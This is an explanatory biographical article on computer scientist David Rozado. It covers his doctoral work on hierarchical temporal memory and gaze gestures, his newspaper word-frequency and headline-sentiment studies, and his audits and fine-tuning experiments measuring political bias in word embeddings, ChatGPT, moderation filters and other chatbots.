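# David Rozado: career and research on political bias in the media and AI

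## Education, early research and the post at Otago Polytechnic

David Rozado is a computer scientist and associate professor at Otago Polytechnic, a public college in Dunedin, New Zealand. His best-known work measures political bias in ChatGPT and similar AI systems. Before that, he counted politically charged words in newspapers, and earlier still he worked on pattern recognition and ways to control a computer with the eyes.

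He audits large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers first train a base model on raw text. It can continue a passage but has not been trained to converse or follow instructions. Fine-tuning then changes how the model responds by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a base model into a chatbot, and outsiders can use it to push a model's answers in a direction they choose. A chatbot's political slant can therefore come from the raw text, the later training, or both.

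### Degrees and first research posts

Rozado earned a bachelor's degree in information systems, with honours, from Boston University in 2002 and a master's in bioinformatics from the Freie Universität Berlin in 2005. He lists both degrees in his doctoral thesis, *Analysis and Extension of Hierarchical Temporal Memory for Multivariable Time Series* (Rozado Fernández, 2011), which he wrote under his full surname at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid.

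From November 2003 to October 2005, while in Berlin, he was also a research assistant at the Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics. He worked on algorithms that predict exon splicing enhancers, short stretches of the genome that influence how a cell cuts and rejoins its RNA copy of a gene. He moved to Madrid in February 2007 as a research and teaching assistant and stayed until December 2011. His thesis, supervised by Francisco B. Rodríguez Ortiz and Pablo Varona Martínez, is dated 29 July 2011. He made research visits to Oxford and to the IT University of Copenhagen, whose free eye-tracking software he used in his experiments.

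### The doctoral thesis

Hierarchical temporal memory (HTM) is a pattern-recognition algorithm that Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George modelled on the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain, where much of perception and language takes place. It is a tree of small processing units called nodes. Each bottom node receives a small patch of the input, such as a few pixels of an image. Higher nodes receive the output of those below them, and a single node at the top covers the whole input.

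Every node below the top level learns in the same way. It stores the patterns that recur in its patch, which reduces an almost unlimited range of inputs to a finite list. It then groups patterns that tended to follow one another during training, however different they look. For example, as a vertical bar drifts across a patch of an image, each position produces a different arrangement of pixels. The node groups these arrangements because they occur in sequence, so it gives the same output wherever the bar is. Training goes layer by layer, because a node can start learning only when the nodes beneath it have finished. The trainer supplies the correct labels at the top level. Rozado's own version of the algorithm reached 93% accuracy on 48 simple black-and-white drawings with some noise and distortion added.

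HTM does less well with patterns that unfold over time, such as words in sign language. One snapshot of the hands may belong to several signs, and only the order of the snapshots shows which sign it is. The usual top node categorizes each snapshot separately, so Rozado had to label a whole sign with the category its snapshots received most often, which discards most of the information about order. In theory, extra layers should help a network handle slower patterns, but in his tests on sign language, accuracy stopped improving after three layers.

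To solve this, Rozado added one more node on top, which stores the whole sequence of signals that arrives from below while someone makes a sign. The node compares the sequence from each new sign with all the stored ones and gives the sign the label of the closest match. For the comparison, Rozado borrowed the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm of 1970 from bioinformatics, where biologists use it to measure how similar two genetic sequences are.

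The algorithm lines up two sequences, leaving gaps where that improves the fit, and finds the best total score. It does so by filling in a table. The cell in row *i* and column *j* holds the best score for aligning the first *i* elements of one sequence, *x*, with the first *j* elements of the other, *y*:

D(i, j) = max { D(i−1, j−1) + s(xᵢ, yⱼ),  D(i−1, j) + g,  D(i, j−1) + g }

Here *s* is the score for pairing two elements and *g* is the penalty for a gap. When Rozado applied the method to eye movements, he scored a match as 3 and a mismatch or a gap as −1.

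Suppose that the letters stand for areas of a computer screen and that the stored pattern is a glance at A, then B, then C. The user performs it, but the camera misses B, so the incoming sequence is only A, C. The table then looks like this, with the stored pattern running down the side:

| | (start) | A | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| A | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | −3 | 1 | 5 |

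The last cell takes the largest of three numbers: 2 + 3 = 5 along the diagonal, where C matches C; 2 − 1 = 1 from above; and 1 − 1 = 0 from the left. The final score is 5, which is two matches minus one gap. Order matters a great deal, because the same incoming sequence scores 0 against a stored pattern C, B, A, which contains the same areas. Speed matters much less, because a slow movement recorded as A, A, B, C still scores 8 against A, B, C, one point below a perfect 9.

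Rozado tested the extended network on a public collection of 95 signs from Australian Sign Language. One native signer had made each sign 27 times while wearing gloves with sensors that recorded hand position, wrist angle and finger bend 100 times a second. For comparison, he ran two established methods on the same data. Hidden Markov models are a standard statistical technique for sequences, and TClass, a program by the data set's creator, searches for features that the user has specified in advance.

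| Method | Signs recognised correctly |
|---|---|
| Rozado's basic HTM, best version | 38% |
| Probabilistic HTM from the company Numenta | 61% |
| Extended HTM, best single network | 74% |
| Hidden Markov models | 88% |
| Extended HTM, seven networks pooled | 91% |
| TClass | 93% |

In his thesis, Rozado gives 91% as his main result and describes it as level with the established methods. That comparison needs a qualification, because he reached 91% by adding up the scores of seven networks, each working from a different version of the data, such as the speed of the hands instead of their position. The best single network reached 74%, well behind both rival methods, neither of which had the benefit of pooling. The extra node clearly helped, since the basic network without it had reached only 38%. Rozado also argued that his method, unlike TClass, did not need a person to decide in advance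 which features to look for.

He also found that every method became more accurate when he removed the ten signs it confused most often. He concluded that the field needed standard data sets, because researchers could raise a score just by choosing the vocabulary.

The thesis then covers eye movements. An eye tracker can replace a mouse for pointing, but it cannot distinguish looking at a button to read it from looking at it to press it. Researchers call this the Midas touch problem. One way to avoid it is the gaze gesture, a deliberate sequence of eye movements that stands for a command. Rozado mainly had in mind people with severe paralysis, but also settings such as surgery, where the hands are busy. He presented work on the idea with both supervisors at a conference the same year, in Rozado Fernandez, Rodríguez and Varona's *Gaze Gesture Recognition with Hierarchical Temporal Memory Networks*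 (2011).

Sorting recorded gestures into types is fairly easy, and ordinary HTM did it with up to 96% accuracy on a set of 50. Live use is harder because the software must also ignore eye movements that are not gestures. With ordinary HTM, the scores for real gestures and normal browsing overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them. With the extended version, the two sets of scores were almost completely separate.

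Fifteen people tried the live system, using ten gestures and a webcam-based tracker that cost less than $50. It recognised 98% of gestures when users held their gaze still for 0.4 seconds to mark the start and the end, and 94% when they did not. The pauses lengthened a simple three-stroke gesture from 0.8 to 2 seconds, and users preferred to leave them out, even if that meant some false alarms.

It is less clear how much HTM, the brain-inspired part, contributed. In a separate experiment with a head-mounted camera, Rozado used sequence alignment alone and reached 94%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the equipment was different, but alignment evidently accounted for much of the performance.

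### CSIRO, 2012 to 2015

Rozado continued working on assistive technology at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, where he was a postdoctoral fellow from January 2012 to April 2015. His work included brain-computer interfaces for people recovering the use of an arm or hand. In these systems, electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical activity while the patient imagines moving the limb, and software treats the imagined movement as a command. He also worked on eye tracking and pupillometry, the measurement of pupil size.

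A 2015 paper of his used gaze to load web pages in advance. People generally look at a link before they click on it, so a browser connected to an eye tracker can start fetching the page before the click and shorten the wait. The gaze gestures in his thesis were commands that the user had to learn and perform, whereas here the user just reads as usual. Mistakes also matter less than they do with gestures, because a wrong prediction only wastes a download, while a falsely detected gesture triggers an action the user didn't intend.

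### Otago Polytechnic and Te Pūkenga

In April 2015 Rozado joined Otago Polytechnic, where he teaches data science and machine learning. His newspaper studies and chatbot tests all date from his time there. His affiliation appears sometimes as Otago Polytechnic and sometimes as Te Pūkenga, or the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, because the government reorganised his employer twice while he stayed in the same job.

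Te Pūkenga, a national body founded in 2020, merged New Zealand's polytechnics. A polytechnic that joined it lost its board and its separate legal existence and became a business division, as the Tertiary Education Commission explained in *ITP transition from subsidiaries to business units nears completion*. Otago Polytechnic became a division on 1 November 2022. From that day, the polytechnic's name on its own website referred to Te Pūkenga and its Otago division, according to Otago Polytechnic's *Te Pūkenga Network* (2023).

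The merger lasted a little over three years. In late 2023, a new government announced that it intended to break up Te Pūkenga, and the law that did so, the New Zealand Parliament's *Education and Training (Vocational Education and Training System) Amendment Act 2025*, received assent on 21 October 2025. The Tertiary Education Commission's *Ten polytechnics established* lists Otago Polytechnic among the ten stand-alone institutions that began operating on 1 January 2026. It again has its own council and chief executive. What was left of Te Pūkenga, by then officially the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology, still existed on 1 May 2026, when an update to the Commission's *Changes to the vocational education and training (VET) system* (2026) listed its closure among the remaining tasks.

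It is unclear when Rozado became an associate professor. Staff at Otago Polytechnic apply for the title, and the polytechnic did not name him among those it appointed after the late 2021 round or the following year. He may already have held the title, since the polytechnic's policy also allows it to consider new employees, or he may have received it later. He had it by the time the Otago Daily Times published *Award-winner ‘humbled and grateful’*, after he won a prize in September 2025.

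That prize was the AI Research Pioneer award at the first Aotearoa AI Awards. AI Forum New Zealand (2025), a member-funded industry body, announced the winners in Auckland on 17 September 2025. It credited Rozado with drawing attention to bias in AI and with making opaque systems more transparent and accountable. Rozado told the Otago Daily Times that he was surprised, and that he knew several researchers in the country who deserved it as much or more. He called his current subject "epistemic integrity", roughly whether an AI system handles evidence fairly and accurately. He also took the award as a sign that polytechnics produce worthwhile research, when the sector was under heavy pressure.

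## From newspaper language to ChatGPT, 2019 to 2023

At Otago Polytechnic, Rozado added computational content analysis to his work on assistive technology. This field uses programs to measure features of large bodies of text. His author's note in *Themes in Academic Literature* lists it and accessibility software as his two research interests. His newspaper research began with one newspaper, the New York Times. In *Prejudice and Victimization Themes in New York Times Discourse* (2020), he tracked words such as "racism", "homophobia" and "oppression" in its articles from January 1970 to December 2018.

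### Counting words in 47 news outlets

Rozado then worked with the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi and the psychologist Jamin Halberstadt to extend the count to the wider American press. Their 2021 paper, *Prevalence of Prejudice-Denoting Words in News Media Discourse*, covers 27 million news and opinion articles that 47 popular outlets published between 1970 and 2019. They counted words that name kinds of prejudice, such as "racism" or "sexism".

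A raw count mostly reflects how much an outlet publishes, so studies of this kind need a rate:

f(w, t) = n(w, t) / N(t)

Here *n* is the number of times the word *w* appears in year *t*, and *N* is the total number of words in that year's articles. Suppose a newspaper prints "sexism" 50 times in 10 million words one year, and 150 times in 15 million words some years later. The count has tripled, but the rate has only doubled, from 5 to 10 per million words.

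Words for prejudice over ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation and religion became much more frequent between 2010 and 2019 in most of the outlets, both left-leaning and right-leaning. The rise started before 2015 and seemed to speed up afterwards. Donald Trump's campaign and presidency were an obvious possible cause, so the three researchers added data up to 30 June 2021. Al-Gharbi reasoned that if Trump had been driving the trend, it should stall or reverse once he left office. In a Newsweek article, *The Media's 'Great Awokening' Preceded Trump and has Continued Uninterrupted* (2021), they reported that it showed no sign of slowing in the first half-year of Joe Biden's presidency. They called the result preliminary, and six months is a short period for such a test.

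Such a count is good evidence that journalists used a word more often, but it doesn't show why. Prejudice may have become more common, newspapers may have reported more of it, or writers may have started applying the word to things they used to call something else. The count also doesn't distinguish articles that make careless accusations of racism from articles that complain about them.

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, addressed this problem in May 2023, after Elon Musk tweeted about a chart of words about racism. David Rothschild of Microsoft Research told the site that publications were covering prejudice more at a time when the public was more attuned to it and politicians were talking about it more. He thought the chart was no more evidence of media "manipulation" than the decision of many of the same publications to cover Musk.

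The researchers did not settle the cause. In the Newsweek article, al-Gharbi and colleagues wrote that media language might ignore, reflect or perhaps inform wider social trends. A year later, Rozado and Halberstadt cited the word count as evidence that news content can predict public opinion. This does not establish causation, because some third development could affect newspapers first and the public later.

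Rozado then applied the method to academic papers and, in *The Prevalence of Prejudice-Denoting Terms in Spanish Newspapers* (2022), to the press in Spain.

### The tone of headlines

A list of words can't capture tone, so for the next study Rozado used language models to classify the text. In *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* (2022), Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt analysed 23 million headlines from 47 American outlets between 2000 and 2019. One model labelled each headline as positive or negative, and the other assigned it one of six emotions or marked it as neutral. Both were Transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and other researchers had already fine-tuned them for these tasks.

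To check the labels, the team paid people in the United States to rate a sample by hand. For positive or negative sentiment, the model matched the human label for 75% of 1,120 headlines, while human raters agreed with one another 80% of the time. For emotion, the model matched the human label for 39% of 5,353 headlines, compared with 14% for random guessing, while human raters agreed with one another 36% of the time. The researchers dropped "surprise" because the model identified it no better than chance.

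A model that often mislabels individual headlines can still detect a trend. For example, a model might label as angry 40% of the truly angry headlines and 10% of the others. If the true share of angry headlines rises from 10% to 20%, the measured share rises from 13% to 16%. The model gets the direction right but understates the change. Rozado and colleagues ran simulations with their model's actual error rates. Noise hid the trend at 100 headlines a year, but at 10,000 the trend was detectable for every emotion except surprise. Their data had more than 300,000 headlines for every year. This reasoning assumes that the model makes the same kinds of mistakes in 2000 as in 2019, because averaging can't remove an error that changes over time.

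Headlines became more negative over the two decades, and more steeply after about 2010. The researchers put the fall in average sentiment at 314%, a figure that is easy to misread. The scale runs from negative to positive, so the percentage depends heavily on how close to zero the average started. The changes in emotion are easier to interpret:

| Emotion | Change in share of headlines, 2000 to 2019 |
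|---|---|
| Fear | +150% |
| Anger | +104% |
| Sadness | +54% |
| Disgust | +29% |
| Neutral | −30% |

Right-leaning outlets used more negative and more angry headlines than left-leaning ones throughout, but the two groups followed similar trends (a correlation of 0.82 for sentiment). The mix of outlets changed because some sites popular in 2019 did not exist in 2000. When the team repeated the analysis with only the 18 outlets that had headlines for every year, the overall results were similar, though the decline among right-leaning outlets was milder.

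The researchers said they could only speculate about the causes. Facebook and Twitter added their "like" and "retweet" buttons in 2009, and media companies soon began testing many versions of a headline to see which drew the most clicks. Both changes could have encouraged negative headlines. The researchers also couldn't tell whether right-leaning outlets described the same events more harshly or chose grimmer topics. The "negative" label also doesn't distinguish a headline about a selfish politician from one about a defamed politician.

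### Word embeddings

Rozado had already moved from studying newspaper language to studying software that learns from such language. *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, which he published in April 2020, connects his media research to his later work on chatbots. A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, usually 300 in the models he examined. A program learns the numbers from a large collection of text, giving similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. The numbers also reflect facts about society. In a model built from Google News, for example, the names of professions with many women are closer to "woman" than to "man".

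Other researchers had used this property to look for bias, mainly against women and ethnic minorities. Rozado searched the literature in April 2019 and found 28 papers on bias in word embeddings, of which 26 mentioned gender and 15 mentioned race or ethnicity. None dealt with political orientation, and none considered that a gender bias might disadvantage men. He cited this narrow focus as his reason for testing a wider range of groups.

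His method starts by drawing a line between two opposed groups. For politics, he added up the embeddings of words for conservatives to make one pole, **p**₁, and did the same with words for liberals to make the other, **p**₂. The line between them is the axis **a**, and each word **w** gets a position on it:

**a** = **p**₂ − **p**₁  position of **w** = (**w** · **a**) / |**a**|

In a toy model with two numbers per word, the conservative pole is (3, 1) and the liberal pole is (1, 3), so the axis from conservative to liberal is (−2, 2). If "generous" is (1, 2), multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the axis and adding the results gives −2 + 4 = 2, on the liberal side. If "stingy" is (2, 1), the result is −4 + 2 = −2, on the conservative side. Dividing by the length of the axis changes the scale but doesn't move a word to the other side.

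Two words are weak evidence, so Rozado placed 3,623 words on each axis, taken from a standard list that labels each word positive or negative. He then calculated the correlation between these labels and the words' positions. A correlation of zero means that positive and negative words are spread evenly between the groups. The further it is from zero, the more strongly the model associates one of the groups with positive words. As a check, he tried axes with an obviously good end, such as disease to health, and the positive words clustered at that end, as expected.

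Rozado applied the test to seven widely used models. All of them associated conservatives with negative words and liberals with positive ones. Most also linked negative words to first names common among African Americans, as earlier researchers had reported. He found what he called underreported biases against conservatives, working-class and middle-class people, boys, the elderly, plain-looking people, Muslims and people without religious faith. Most models associated women with positive words more than they did men, so he thought concern about bias against women in these models was perhaps overstated. He pointed out that the models associated "programmer" and "engineer" more with men, but also "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer".

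The results held when he used 16 other word lists or removed a quarter of the words that defined each pole. The seven models' results had an average correlation of 0.77, which he took as a sign that the associations are common across many kinds of text. This is weaker evidence than seven independent models would provide, because three were trained on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and two others partly on Wikipedia.

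Rozado had doubts about calling these associations "bias". Negative words may cluster around old age because people fear death, and a model that links nursing with women reflects who works as a nurse. He wanted separate terms for a model that captures a real statistical pattern and a model whose errors harm a group. His method can't distinguish between the two, and it doesn't show that any system built on the embeddings treated anyone unfairly.

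Rozado suggested that the left-leaning politics of universities might have created blind spots that led others to miss these biases. He acknowledged that this would not explain the neglect of bias against Muslims, and added that he was almost certainly biased too.

### Fifteen political tests for ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Rozado told Shelby Kearns, in a *Q+A* for the news site Campus Reform, that he had learned from his earlier research how little academics had written about political bias in machine learning, despite the risk that someone could use such systems to shape opinion. He said this made testing ChatGPT "an obvious next step".

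Rozado published his first results on ChatGPT on 5 December, according to the online magazine UnHerd. They pointed to a left-liberal outlook, but *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave more weight to how pro-Western the answers were and how far they avoided controversy. When Rozado retested ChatGPT using a version from 15 December, it had moved towards the centre on two of his four tests.

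In January, Rozado ran a larger round, giving ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, which are questionnaires that place respondents on a political scale. He typed in the questions by hand, often adding an instruction to choose one of the listed answers, then entered ChatGPT's choices on each test's website. For 14 of the tests he used the version of 9 January 2023. That version refused to answer some questions in the Pew Research Center's quiz, so he used the December version's answers for that test.

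Fourteen tests classified ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning, and the Nolan Test classified them as centrist. The answers favoured higher taxes on the wealthy, more immigration, abortion rights and legal marijuana, and opposed the death penalty. When Rozado asked ChatGPT about its politics directly, it mostly replied that it had none. He objected to this combination more than to any single answer. In *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), he argued that a chatbot may properly state that vaccines do not cause autism, because evidence settles the question. He wanted it to set out the legitimate views on questions that evidence alone can't settle, such as abortion or the death penalty.

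The figure of 14 out of 15 overstates the amount of independent evidence, because six of the tests came from one website, IDRlabs. Rozado repeated some tests and saw only mild variation, but typing by hand limited how often he could repeat them. He also acknowledged that the tests may not measure political orientation reliably, a problem that later became central to the debate. Other researchers reached a similar result with different material. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a German study that put 630 political statements to ChatGPT, most of them from voting advice tools, and found a pro-environmental, left-libertarian slant.

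Rozado did not claim to know the cause, but he suggested several possibilities: text from influential institutions whose staff lean left, the people who rated ChatGPT's answers during training, the instructions those raters received, and OpenAI's design choices and filters. He told Kearns that only OpenAI had the information to decide between them, and he called for independent audits.

### Which insults the filter flagged

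The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, published the same results on 14 March 2023 in Rozado's brief *Danger in the Machine*, along with an experiment on OpenAI's content moderation system. That system is a separate model that checks text for hateful, threatening or sexual content, so an app can block it or warn the user.

Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to create 6,764 insults. He used the same insults for each group, changing only the group's name, and compared the average hate scores. The system was much more likely to flag an insult about women than the same insult about men. It also gave higher scores to insults about liberals than about conservatives, and about Democrats than about Republicans.

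These differences were far too consistent to be chance, but they varied in size. Whether the target was women or men explained about 8% of the variation in scores, and whether it was Democrats or Republicans explained about 2%. The rest came from factors such as the adjective and the wording of the sentence.

In the full ranking, disabled, Black and gay people were near the top and wealthy people and Republicans near the bottom. Rozado concluded that the system often gave more protection to groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. He listed the elderly, the poor and people with little education as exceptions, because they got relatively little protection. Scores also depended on the label used for a group, with insults about "Blacks" scoring well above the same insults about "African Americans".

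The design is stronger than that of the political tests because the paired sentences differ only in the group they mention, and no one has to interpret an answer. It does not show why the filter treats the groups differently. OpenAI may have wanted to protect some groups more, or the filter may have learned from examples in which real hate speech targeted those groups more often.

### RightWingGPT and DepolarizingGPT

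In February 2023 Rozado built a model with the opposite slant, which he half-jokingly named RightWingGPT. He said he started from Davinci, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family and a close relative of ChatGPT (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *RightWingGPT*, 2023). He fine-tuned it to favour traditional family values, low taxes, free markets and a strong military.

The training material included 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political tests, and longer answers that drew partly on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. The number of long answers is 224 in the brief but 489 in Rozado's February post, as quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*. Rozado used another OpenAI model to rephrase the examples, expanding the set to 5,282 pairs of prompts and responses. The computing cost less than $300.

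Rozado then gave the model political tests that he had not used in training, and it consistently scored right of centre. He wanted to show how cheaply anyone could change a model's politics, and warned that people might flock to chatbots that confirmed their views. The experiment supports the point about cost, but it doesn't show where ChatGPT's own slant came from, since a model that is easy to push to the right could have acquired its original leaning at any stage. A few people tried RightWingGPT in a private demonstration, but Rozado could not afford to host it for the public.

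The project drew coverage from the New York Times and Wired, and it led Rozado to collaborate with Steve McIntosh, a political philosopher who runs a think tank called the Institute for Cultural Evolution. They told Fox News that they planned to add a left-wing model and a third that would try to bring the two sides together, and that they hoped to launch in July 2023. They presented the finished chatbot, DepolarizingGPT, that December in an opinion article, *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*.

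DepolarizingGPT gives three answers to every question. For the left-wing answers, Rozado and McIntosh fine-tuned a model on publications such as The Atlantic and The New Republic, and for the right-wing answers they used publications such as National Review and City Journal. The third answer is less neutral than the word "centrist" suggests, because it was trained on the political philosophy of McIntosh's institute. Rozado and McIntosh wanted it to combine values from both sides rather than take a midpoint between them, and admitted that some answers fell short of this. Their article gives no measurements of whether reading the three answers makes anyone less polarized.

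In *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT The 3-Answer Political AI Chatbot*, McIntosh later announced an upgrade to OpenAI's GPT-4o for the third answer. He kept the service free. Rozado also presented the three models at a conference of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. By then he had tested many chatbots besides ChatGPT, and he told the audience that many of the most popular ones also gave left-of-centre answers.

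## Comparing many models and changing the method, 2024 to 2026

Rozado's 2023 tests covered one chatbot, and he typed in the questions by hand. For *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, published in the journal PLOS ONE in 2024, he automated the testing and gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models. The models included versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Llama and Qwen. Each model took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 test runs.

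His program put every question in a fresh chat, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. It added to the question a randomly chosen introduction and a request to pick one of the listed answers. GPT-3.5 then matched each reply to an answer on the test. Rozado checked 119 of these matches and agreed with 93% of them. When a model gave no usable answer, the program tried again, up to ten times. A third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly because it replied that it had no political preferences.

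Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. On the Political Compass, which scores economic and social views from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.7 on economics (left) and −4.2 on social views (libertarian). The Nolan Test was again the exception and classified most models as centrists. Rozado thought this discrepancy was a reason to examine how valid such tests are.

To find out where the slant came from, he also tested five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the centre, but he called the result inconclusive because such a score can come from moderate views or from answers that cancel out. Choosing answers at random gave almost the same scores. The base models' replies were often incoherent, and Rozado agreed with only 56% of GPT-3.5's matches between those replies and the test answers. The slant might arise in later training, or the raw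 text may already contain a slant that shows only once a model can answer questions properly.

He also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into the three models behind DepolarizingGPT. The left-wing and right-wing versions were each trained on only about 7 million tokens (words or parts of words), and all three models scored roughly where he had intended on the tests. As with the first RightWingGPT, this did not show where the slant in commercial chatbots came from.

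Rozado found it noteworthy that models from so many organisations gave similar results. Developers had possibly trained their models partly on text written by ChatGPT, which could pass on its leanings. He doubted that this fully explained the similarity, because every developer would have had to use enough of that text to determine its model's politics. Raters' instructions, which he had already suggested as a cause in 2023, or wider cultural norms could also produce an unintended slant. He warned against reading his results as evidence of deliberate bias. The 24 models were also not all independent of one another, since OpenHermes is a further-trained version of a model from the French company Mistral, whose own models were also in the sample.

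### The objection to forced choices

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues argued in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that multiple-choice political tests reveal little about how models behave in normal use, where people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". They reviewed 12 studies that had used the Political Compass on language models, including Rozado's, and found that ten had pushed the model to pick one of the test's four options. The test has 62 statements and no neutral answer.

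The team also gave the statements to ten models without pushing them to choose an option. Four never picked one, a fifth did so once, and the model that did so most often picked one only about three-quarters of the time. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that didn't count as valid answers. The model argued for both sides in 63 of them and refused to answer in only six. A forced choice therefore discards many balanced replies and records a side that the model might not otherwise have taken.

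When the team did force an answer, small changes in wording changed the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on social views when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Shifts like these were larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. However, both models in this experiment stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every wording.

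Replying in the PLOS ONE paper, Rozado rejected the spinning arrow image because his results pointed in a similar direction across models, tests and repeats. A model's score typically varied by only about 8% from one repeat to the next.

Both findings can be true. Röttger and colleagues used one wording for a whole test, so its effect could build up over 62 statements, whereas Rozado's program chose a new wording for each question, so the effects could largely cancel out. His averages are therefore better evidence of which way a model leans than of its exact position. He accepted that the objection to forced choices was stronger, and he recommended that future studies examine open-ended answers.

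*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that newer models' apparent stances still depend on how researchers prompt them, and that larger models are no more consistent, except in the DeepSeek family. The paper also cautions that some disagreement between methods comes from mislabelled answers, refusals or replies that miss the main point, and that the model's underlying stance may be stable in these cases.

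### Four measures in one ranking

Rozado followed his own recommendation in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute. He conceded in its summary that forced choices don't reflect how people typically use chatbots. He kept the political tests as one of four measures and based the other three on text the models wrote freely.

One measure compares a model's vocabulary with that of the US Congress. Rozado compiled 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use much more than Republicans, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 with the opposite pattern, such as "balanced budget". He had each model write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He then compared its use of these phrases with each party's:

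vocabulary score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical and grows as they become more different. A negative score means the model's language is closer to the Democrats'. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results had a correlation of 0.80 with the political ratings that AllSides, a company that assesses media bias, gave the outlets.

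All the chatbots were closer to the Democrats. A score of zero may not be the right neutral point, though, because even RightWingGPT scored only slightly on the Republican side. Rozado suggested the phrases Republicans favour may be rarer in everyday English.

For the next two measures, he had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label the policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and rate how positively the models wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists. The final measure averaged the results of three political orientation tests. The chatbots leaned left on all of these measures as well.

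The four measures use different scales, so Rozado converted each result to a z-score and averaged the four:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here *x* is the model's result, μ is the average for all the models and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the results are spread. Suppose that models on average describe left-wing figures more warmly than right-wing ones by 0.30 points, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A model with a gap of 0.20 gets a z-score of −1. Its gap is smaller than average, but it still favours left-wing figures. The combined score can therefore rank models, but it can't show how far any of them is from neutral.

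Among 20 chatbots, Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B ranked as the least biased, followed by xAI's Grok. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came 6th and GPT-4o 17th, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash came last. Four of the top five were small models, and their size may have improved their rankings. Rozado noted that incoherent text can make a base model's slant look weaker than it is, and clumsy writing by a small chatbot could have the same effect.

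The base models scored near the centre on the political tests, as before, but leaned slightly left on the other three measures. This weakens the suggestion that the slant appears only in later training.

The study largely answers the objection to forced choices, but the AI judge may itself be biased, and Rozado acknowledged that a different mix of measures might produce a different ranking. Adding more measures of this kind also can't establish whether a model that praises one politician more than another is biased or the politician deserves the praise.

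### Separating preference from poor reasoning

That distinction soon mattered for government policy, when President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025 that barred "woke" AI from federal contracts. The order required both "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking" from the systems the government buys, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, an October 2025 news report.

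Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on forecasting, objected that the order doesn't specify how to measure these two goals or what to do when they conflict. For example, a model that treats a flat Earth and a round one as equally plausible is neutral but wrong. They proposed measuring the goals separately in *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a project page on the funding site Manifund.

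Viewpoint preference (VP) is a model's tendency to favour some viewpoints, people or institutions, whether or not the facts support it. Rozado's earlier studies had mostly measured this, and the proposal describes it as the least conclusive approach. Epistemic integrity (EI) covers how well a model reasons about evidence and opposing views. Rozado and Tetlock planned to test it in three ways:

- Turnabout tests give a model the same case twice with only the political cues swapped, and check whether its judgement changes.
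- Perspective-taking tests check whether it can present each side's arguments convincingly and without caricature.
- Factual tests check whether it recalls facts correctly and whether its forecasts are accurate, whichever side the answer favours.

They then combined the two quantities into a measure of ideological bias (IB):

IB = VP × (1 − EI)

Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1. Model A has a preference of 0.6 and an integrity score of 0.9, so its bias is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06. Model B has a preference of 0.2 and an integrity score of 0.5, so its bias is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. Model A's preference is three times as strong, but its bias score is lower because it handles evidence better. A model with an integrity score of 1 would have a bias of zero, however strong its preference.

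This works for factual questions, where there is no reason to call a model biased for favouring the side that the evidence supports. It works less well for questions of value. A model could assess every study fairly, describe both sides accurately and still urge every user to oppose the death penalty. The formula could give that model a score of zero, although in 2023 Rozado had wanted chatbots to set out the legitimate views on such questions.

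Averaging preference and integrity across topics before calculating bias can also understate it. Suppose a model has a preference of 0.8 and an integrity of 0.5 on immigration, but no preference and perfect integrity on taxation. Its bias is 0.4 on immigration and 0 on taxation, for an average of 0.2. Averaging the inputs first gives a preference of 0.4 and an integrity of 0.75, so the formula gives only 0.1, half the correct average, because the perfect score on taxation raises the average integrity. Rozado and Tetlock also plot VP and EI as separate coordinates, which avoids the problem with questions of value, but a researcher would still need to look at each topic separately.

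### Turnabout tests on thirty models

Rozado reported the main results in an update to the Manifund page around May 2026. The team had run turnabout tests on thirty models in two groups of experiments.

In one group, the models judged material that had little or nothing to do with politics, such as mathematical proofs, computer code, paintings and CVs. Only the politics of the person connected with it changed. If a model gives the same proof 8 out of 10 when the author is left-wing and 7 when the author is right-wing, the difference can't come from the proof. On average, the models slightly favoured left-leaning people, and more capable models did so less.

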